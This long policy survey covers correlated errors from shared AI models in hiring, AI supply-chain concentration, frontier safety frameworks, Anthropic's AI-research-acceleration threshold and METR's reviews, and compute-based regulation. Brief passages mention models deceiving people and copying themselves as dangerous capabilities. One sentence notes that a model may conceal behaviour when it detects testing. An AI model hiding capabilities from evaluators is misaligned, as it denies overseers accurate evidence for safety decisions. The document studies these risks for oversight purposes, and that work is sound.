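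The most questionable assumption is that recruiters make independent errors. If they share prejudices, firms lose less variety by switching to an algorithm. The theorem therefore shows that a shared algorithm can harm the firms that use it, but not how often this happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the harm would be hard to notice because nothing visibly breaks.

### Shared data and shared models

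Competing firms often use similar but not identical systems. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will more often fail the same people.

They first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using records such as the US census, they trained separate models to predict different things about the same people, including whether a person had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other, each learned from its own sample of the same population. They ran both versions with three datasets and four kinds of model.

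When models shared a sample, more people generally got a wrong answer from every model, even though the models' average accuracy hardly changed. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. The effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, whose scores stayed close to 1. An auditor who compared only racial groups could miss a person who gets a wrong answer from every model.

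The results for foundation models were mixed. The team built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, training some from scratch and basing others on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Under the hypothesis, the systems trained from scratch should have had the least overlap in their failures, but they had the most. The team suspects that these systems picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had learned from a far larger collection. A shared foundation model may therefore reduce correlated failure if everyone would otherwise train on the same small dataset.

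Failures also overlapped more when the team trained only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP than when they fine-tuned the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model. But a light form of fine-tuning that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as little overlap as full fine-tuning, so the proportion of parameters that models share poorly predicts how much their failures overlap.

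None of these systems was used to make real decisions about people, and both foundation models are small by current standards. Bommasani and colleagues left open whether sharing homogenizes outcomes in actual hiring.

### Models from different companies

An employer worried about monoculture might choose a different supplier from its competitors, but that only helps if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the published answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

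| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten possible answers, while those on HELM have four.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the software firm Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. If the pattern has continued, today's much stronger models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

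Some of this agreement could arise even between unrelated models, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally likely. Whatever the cause, shared mistakes are a problem for developers who use one model to grade another, since the grader will tend to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. The team found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, sometimes by the most when both came from the same company.

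They also ran a test closer to hiring, in which 20 language models scored 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have received none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants.

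Using different models therefore helped a great deal, though much less than independent choices would have. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates any sensible recruiter would have rejected. The simulation also left out adjustments real firms make, such as fine-tuning on their own records or having a person read borderline applications.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasting. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on each of 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He measured each model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

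For k forecasters of similar quality whose errors have an average correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters who would be equally useful:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. By this measure, averaging all three is very little better than asking one.

This correlation probably exaggerates how much the models' blind spots overlap. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, simply because they faced the same outcomes. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, so they are only loosely comparable. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, but removing the 27% of questions that Spiro flagged for this reason left the average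 correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

He then looked for signs that the models' errors were spreading to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found none. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. All three models are much less capable than current ones, and they could not search for recent news, which a company using AI for forecasts would normally let its model do.

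### Dependence on a few suppliers

Correlated errors matter more when many organisations depend on the same few companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* measures that dependence using more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, from November 2022 to October 2026. The researchers searched for documents about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract every business relationship mentioned. After cleaning the data, they had a map of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one had an error and four could not be verified.

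Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 80% of all links. Concentration is greatest in chips and computing, followed by models. The researchers measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities calculate by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. That number is about 18 for chips and computing, where the map includes 740 companies, and about 28 for models, where it includes 1,204.

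These are shares of reported relationships, not of sales, and deals with famous companies are more likely to make the news. Starting the search from model providers also made them look more central. But the researchers think that shares based on revenue would probably show more concentration. They conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The best-connected tenth's share has grown since 2023, but the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also tended to rise, which suggests that concentration is falling.

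The map is most useful for finding dependence that a customer would not notice. For example, IBM has rented OpenAI's models for clients whose applications need a larger model, and ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft. Two employers could therefore buy hiring tools from different vendors and believe they had avoided monoculture while still using the same model.

### The OpenAI outage of November 2026

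Customers of one provider can also fail together for reasons unrelated to a model's decisions. On the afternoon of 21 November 2026, much of OpenAI's service was disrupted for about three and a half hours. At the worst point, 75% of requests failed, both in ChatGPT and in the API that other companies use to access OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's explanation that routine database maintenance disabled both of the copies that its login and authorisation system reads from.

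That system serves all of OpenAI's products, so the failure spread to text, images, audio, file handling, fine-tuning and the tool that customers use to screen for harmful content. The report gives no figure for how many other companies' products failed as a result. A tutoring app that sent every question to OpenAI would have worked poorly that afternoon, however carefully its makers had fine-tuned their model.

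An outage is much easier to deal with than a shared bias. Everyone notices an outage within minutes, and a firm can prepare for one by arranging a second supplier or running a downloadable model on its own computers. Neither precaution would help much against a bias that the second model had also learned.

### Whether adaptation restores variety

One reply to these worries is that firms rarely use a foundation model unchanged. They add their own instructions, data and cut-offs, which should make their mistakes differ. The experiments with CLIP and RoBERTa partly support this, since fine-tuning reduced the overlap in mistakes compared with training only a classifier on top of the model.

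Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out mathematically when models trained on a single dataset can still vary in their errors, in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Training usually involves randomness, such as the order in which a model sees the examples. If a model misjudges an applicant because of an unlucky training run, training five models on the same data with fresh randomness makes it very unlikely that all five will misjudge her. Their proof requires a training method that, given the same random choices, usually produces the same result whichever sample it receives.

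Retraining a model does not help an applicant if the data contains nothing about people like her. Suppose one good nurse in 1,000 attended a particular small college. A random sample of 1,000 good nurses has a 37% chance of including nobody from that college (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If five employers all train on the same sample, there is a 37% chance that none of them has data on such a nurse. If each employer had its own sample of 1,000, that chance would be 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in cases like this, no training method can make up for the missing data.

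Their results cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, and they leave models that are trained separately but share a pretrained component to future work. But the distinction is useful for foundation models, because most developers collect much the same text from the internet. Fine-tuning can add variety only if firms do it separately and on different data. If ten hiring firms each fine-tuned the model on their own records, a nurse who scored poorly on one firm's tool might score well on another's. If 500 hospitals all buy the same one of those ten tools, the variety among the other nine does not help nurses who apply there.

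### Fixing a flaw once

A shared model also has an advantage, because its developer can fix a flaw once for everyone. If 500 hospitals had each built their own hiring tool, each would have to find and fix its own tool's flaws, and many would lack the staff to try.

The correction reaches everyone only if customers move to the new version. A firm that fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the work, and a firm running a downloaded copy may never hear about the flaw. Someone also has to find the flaw before anyone can correct it, which is harder when each employer sees only its own decisions. According to Bommasani and colleagues, investigators could measure outcome homogenization without inspecting the models, but they would have to follow the same individuals from one employer to another, and privacy rules often prevent that. They add that no single organisation causes the problem or can always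 solve it alone, so few have much reason to try. New York City already requires employers to have their hiring algorithms audited, but Kim and colleagues note that little research has examined what happens when several firms share one.

### Applicants who gain

The example of the five employers leaves out that employers have vacancies to fill. If all five wrongly reject one applicant, somebody else gets the job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this with many firms, each with a fixed number of places. Each firm has its own noisy estimate of every applicant's value, except under monoculture, where all the firms share one estimate. Firms make offers to applicants whose estimates are above a cut-off, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

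Firms hire the same total number of people whether they use separate estimates or a single shared one, because the number of places is fixed. With separate estimates, an applicant needs only one firm to rate her above the cut-off, so her highest estimate determines whether she is hired. When there are many firms and very large errors are rare enough, the highest estimate is a reliable guide to ability, and the firms together hire almost exactly the strongest applicants. With a shared estimate, some strong applicants are rejected by every firm, and weaker ones are hired instead.

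But in Peng and Garg's model of monoculture, an applicant who does well on the shared estimate gets an offer from every firm. Everyone who is hired therefore gets their first choice, and applicants are better off on average. A strong applicant has a better chance of getting her ideal job but a worse chance of getting any job. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of applying to many places, an advantage that tends to favour richer families in American college admissions. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, an applicant who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same language model.

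In the same simulation, firms that each used a different company's latest model hired better people than firms that picked from a wider range of models, because the newest models' greater accuracy outweighed their tendency to make the same mistakes. Among firms using language models, those that all used the same randomly chosen model did worst.

Peng and Garg say that their results do not address racial or social bias. If the shared estimate is too low for nurses who trained abroad, those nurses are rejected while other applicants get the extra choice. The result also depends on a fixed number of places. That is a fair assumption for a university or a hospital ward, but a bank that wrongly turns down a borrower does not have to lend the money to anyone else. If every bank used the same faulty model, the total number of loans could fall, and every bank would reject the borrowers it misjudged.

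## Dangerous capabilities and the frameworks for managing them

A biased hiring tool does most of its damage because many employers use it, whereas a model that could help somebody make a deadly virus might cause serious harm through a single user. From 2023 onwards, researchers, companies and governments paid much more attention to such dangers, and developers began to publish procedures for finding dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them.

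### How the meaning of safety widened

In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, which sorted 21 risks into six groups. The groups cover discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from people treating a chatbot as human, and effects on jobs and the environment. The rejected nurses belong in the first group, and a tutoring app that tells a child to mix bleach with acid belongs under misinformation.

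In most of these cases the model has failed in some way, such as by absorbing a prejudice, repeating somebody's phone number or getting a fact wrong. Weidinger and her colleagues also listed help with cyberattacks and weapons, but only as one of the 21 entries. Such help differs from most of the others because the model does harm by working well.

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (May 2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, is about this kind of harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes mounting cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, deceiving and manipulating people, building new AI systems, and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. They wanted developers to test both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Tendencies matter for loss of control, the danger that people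 can no longer direct or stop an AI system. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if it had the abilities to cause extreme harm, assuming that a criminal used it or that it pursued harmful aims of its own.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used this concern to argue for regulation. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and that models spread through theft and open publication. It called on governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. It proposed that developers start by assessing risks before release, letting outsiders examine the model, basing the release decision on the results, and monitoring the model afterwards. Most later frameworks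 include some version of all four practices.

The shift to dangerous capabilities strengthened the case for putting duties on developers. An auditor checking how a model treats nurses who apply for jobs needs the hospital's applications and its cut-off. But a model's knowledge of virology is much the same in any product, so the developer can test for it before anyone builds on the model. Both papers were mostly about future models, however. The models of 2023 could do little of what Shevlane's list describes, and several people who wrote the papers worked for companies that were building the next ones.

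### What NIST asks of a firm

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST divides the work into four functions, which the firm with the hiring tool could apply like this:

| Function | What NIST asks for | What the hiring firm might do |
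|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, clear responsibilities and a stated tolerance for risk | Name a person who can stop a sale |
| Map | An account of the tool's purpose, the people it affects and the possible harms | Record that hospitals will rank nurses with it, including nurses who trained abroad |
| Measure | Tests for those harms, repeated over time | Rewrite 500 applications in more idiomatic English and compare the scores |
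| Manage | Decisions about which risks to reduce, and follow-up | Retrain the tool, or refuse to sell it to hospitals |

A firm that did all this conscientiously would probably have caught the bias against foreign-sounding English. But it could also have found the 9-point gap, recorded it as within its tolerance and sold the tool anyway. NIST divides the four functions into 72 more specific outcomes, but states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. NIST advises a firm to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but the firm decides which risks those are.

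In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, false statements, harmful bias, homogenization and flaws in components from other companies. The profile therefore keeps most of Weidinger's harms and adds the new ones. NIST suggests setting minimum standards that a system must meet before release, but gives no figures for them.

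This freedom is sensible in a document meant for organizations as different as hospitals and banks. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether its model has dangerous capabilities in virology, because NIST does not describe what level of capability should cause alarm or what safeguards that level would require.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers of the most capable models try to answer those questions in frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies on testing for severe risks. Most follow roughly the same steps, illustrated here with the risk of biological weapons.

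The developer begins with a threat model, which describes how its AI model could lead to a disaster. The developer has to identify who might cause the disaster, what stops them today and which obstacle the AI would remove. It might concentrate on people with a science degree and some equipment, because a trained virologist may not need help and a person with no laboratory may fail even with it. In the earlier example, such an amateur has a 2% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with an older model and a 10% chance with a new one.

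A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic paired thresholds with required safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. At the time, all its models had to meet only the second level. One threshold for the third level was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a biological or chemical weapon.

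Nobody can directly measure how much a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, since the only conclusive test would be an attack. Developers instead ask the model exam questions about virology, which is cheap. If it does well, they may run a trial with people. In a 2025 trial of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. A low score may only reflect a poor prompt, so evaluators need to try hard to draw out a model's abilities.

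A trial with about ten people in each group leaves a lot of doubt, and having a good plan is still far from building a working weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Some of these safeguards make misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and closing suspicious accounts. Others protect the model's parameters from theft, since a thief could fine-tune the refusals away.

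Finally the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of amateurs who try to misuse the new model, and those people fall back on the older one. The average chance of success is then

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%

The new model has added 0.4 percentage points to the average chance of success, instead of the 8 it would have added without safeguards. But if the safeguards stop 95% of attempts and each person can make 20 independent attempts, about 64% of amateurs will get past them, and the average chance of success rises to about 7%. Closing accounts after a few suspicious questions can therefore reduce the risk more than slightly improving the filter. The decision also depends on how many people will try, which nobody knows, and on how much risk society should accept for the model's benefits, so even an exact figure would not settle it.

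### From company policies to the Code of Practice

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. It rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk and allowed a release only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

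In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No one could enforce these promises. In March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Several signatories, including Mistral, were not among them.

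The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turned the company practice into a common procedure for models with systemic risk. A signatory has to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. For each systemic risk it identifies, it has to gather evidence, run state-of-the-art evaluations and work out how the harm could occur. It compares the results with risk tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going further, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

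The chapter also covers securing the model's parameters, reporting serious incidents and dividing responsibility within the company. A signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers each model's risks acceptable, and in most cases independent evaluators must also test the model. The main gains over the Seoul commitments are a minimum list of risks that every signatory must include and a public body that can read the reasoning, though each signatory still defines its own risk tiers.

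Anthropic meanwhile loosened the policy that had started the practice. The old version set out capability levels, the safeguards each one required and a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that commitment with more flexible responses (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic has signed the Code, so it has still promised not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable.

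### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold concerning AI that speeds up AI research. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a digest of Anthropic's published material on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the threat as AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could upset international security. If the field is AI itself, each improvement could speed up the next.

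*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the policy's two ways to meet this threshold. A single model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if the company sees, or expects to see, its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April after readers found the wording unclear.

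Measuring progress towards the threshold has been difficult. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate all of it.

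Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

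*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main investigation, which took a small team 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. The team examined results from released and unreleased models, along with data on computing and staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. With measurements this imprecise, a difference between 1.97 and 2 means little.

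A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In her own essay, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency with which researchers use it:

capability = compute × efficiency

If compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, capability grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold in a year, the equivalent of three years' gains at the former pace. Cotra estimates that efficiency gains would have to speed up by two to three times.

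Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a simple economic model where their labour and experimental computing matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Discovering things two to three times as fast with the same computers then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that it would take about ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times, though METR had warned about this sort of self-report in May.

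If Cotra is right, a threshold based on the pace of progress provides a late warning, because it is crossed only after AI has already changed the work a great deal. She concluded from METR's October findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Not all forecasters had expected this. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

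Outsiders cannot fully check any of these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That reason is fair, since the threat model is about AI research going too fast, but a company that simply wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same one. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and indicate which conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know what is missing, which they cannot learn from most companies' safety reports.

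Anthropic announced its own conclusion in a filing for its stock market listing. In October it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it stated that the company had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. Relying on expectations also makes sense for an early warning, since benchmark results measure past research. But as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material METR could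 not publish.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

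Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. A pause on releases does little about this threat, because the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic's own researchers use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay in training, which is more relevant.

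### What experts thought would work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that developers might take. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination. They judged each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The ranges in the table run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

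| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar arrangements | 59–79% |
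| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

The experts generally preferred outside scrutiny to technical fixes. The Code of Practice, published eight months later, included versions of most of these measures but left out limits set by a third party.

The survey is weaker evidence about the policies companies actually have. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. For most of the frameworks of 2024, none of that was true. The respondents were chosen for their record of contributions to the field, and only about six of the 76 worked in industry, where more people might have known what the measures cost. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, but they were asked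 only to flag measures they thought infeasible, so the figure may include many who had no firm view. Most importantly, the ratings are opinions about effectiveness, and almost no measure had a record that could be used to calculate how much harm it prevented.

### Who should set the thresholds

A developer chooses the threshold, runs and interprets the tests, and earns money if the model goes on sale. It can also change its own rules. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and in May 2026 it moved the target date for one set of safety research projects from mid-May to the end of September (Anthropic, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

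Some changes have good reasons. Anthropic postponed those projects to put more people on another safety goal it considered more valuable. A developer that could never revise its policy would also be stuck with its mistakes from 2023. Companies know far more than regulators about what their models can do, so regulators might have set worse thresholds in 2023.

Competition is a harder excuse to assess. If one careful company stops, a less careful one may reach the same capability a few months later, leaving the world no safer. That is a reason for a rule that applies to every company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for legislation as well as voluntary action, and writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Holding back may not always cost a company much. Anthropic's shares jumped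 on the news of its pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), but a day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

The most convincing reply is that publishing a threshold lets other people hold the company to it. METR could argue that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold in July only because Anthropic had set one and let METR look at the data. But Anthropic also decided what METR could publish, and another company could refuse METR access. The Code reduces that problem by giving the AI Office the company's reasoning, but a company can still set its tiers high enough that its next model stays below them. Thresholds set by someone outside the company would prevent this, and at least half of the experts in the Uuk survey thought they would work against each of the four risks. No regulator yet has the staff and access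 that METR needed to assess one of Anthropic's thresholds.

No matter who sets the threshold, a model may conceal behavior it would otherwise show if it detects signs that it is being tested. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence than a test that finds one.

### Whether severe risks crowd out present harms

Many researchers who study discrimination think the new meaning of safety has displaced theirs. The nurses' case gives this view some support. Anthropic deliberately limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and discrimination is not on the Code's list of risks that every signatory must assess. A month spent testing a model's knowledge of virology also leaves evaluators less time to test how it ranks applications.

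Reading about catastrophic AI risks does not seem to distract the public from immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about how newspaper readers respond, but weak evidence about regulators, who have to choose which risks to spend their fixed budgets on.

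Another reply is that older laws already cover discrimination but never required anyone to test whether models can help with weapons. This justifies extra attention to weapons, but it is a weaker reason to let developers choose whether to address discrimination, because those laws mostly apply to employers.

The two aims compete more for staff than for methods. In the Uuk survey, a majority of experts thought each of the eight measures in the table would also reduce harmful bias. A developer that already runs evaluations, hires outside auditors and reports to the AI Office could add a test that rewrites job applications in more idiomatic English. This would cost little compared with a two-day trial on biological weapons.

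## Training compute as the test of which models to regulate

Developers release too many models for a regulator to put each one through a trial like Anthropic's on biological weapons. Lawmakers needed an easier first test to decide which models their rules should cover, and those in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento chose training compute.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, so a rule based on compute can apply before the model is released. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one for now.

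Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that training runs need physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that operations can be counted. In 2024 Meta used about 31 million hours of NVIDIA H100 chip time to train Llama 3.1 405B, equivalent to running 16,000 chips continuously for 80 days.

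Regulators rely on developers to report how much compute they used for training. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent way to verify these figures. Cloud companies' billing records would help, and software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use. But nobody has systematically tested whether the software works when a customer disguises the training.

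Finally, training compute was a reasonably good indicator of a model's ability when the rules were written. In December 2023 the Commission expected a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, then the most capable models in the world. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times that of GPT-3, and GPT-4 was far more capable.

### The thresholds

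| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model | Used since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Required reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
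| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Would have put export controls on unpublished models | Dropped in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Makes a model a frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California | Signed in December 2025 |

South Korea also uses 10²⁶ in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

The EU's lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is only a guide. If a company used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech, the model would meet the criterion but would not count as general-purpose, because it performs one narrow task. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a draft had proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which universities and nonprofits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover. Even at 10²³,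 the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models that met the threshold in July 2025, and perhaps 126 more, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

California's law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

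### How the EU classifies a model

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs months ahead, the notice will often be due before the model is finished.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue for an exception, but the burden of proof is on the provider, which knows the model best. It has to show that the model, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough substantiated, and the model then stays in the systemic-risk category.

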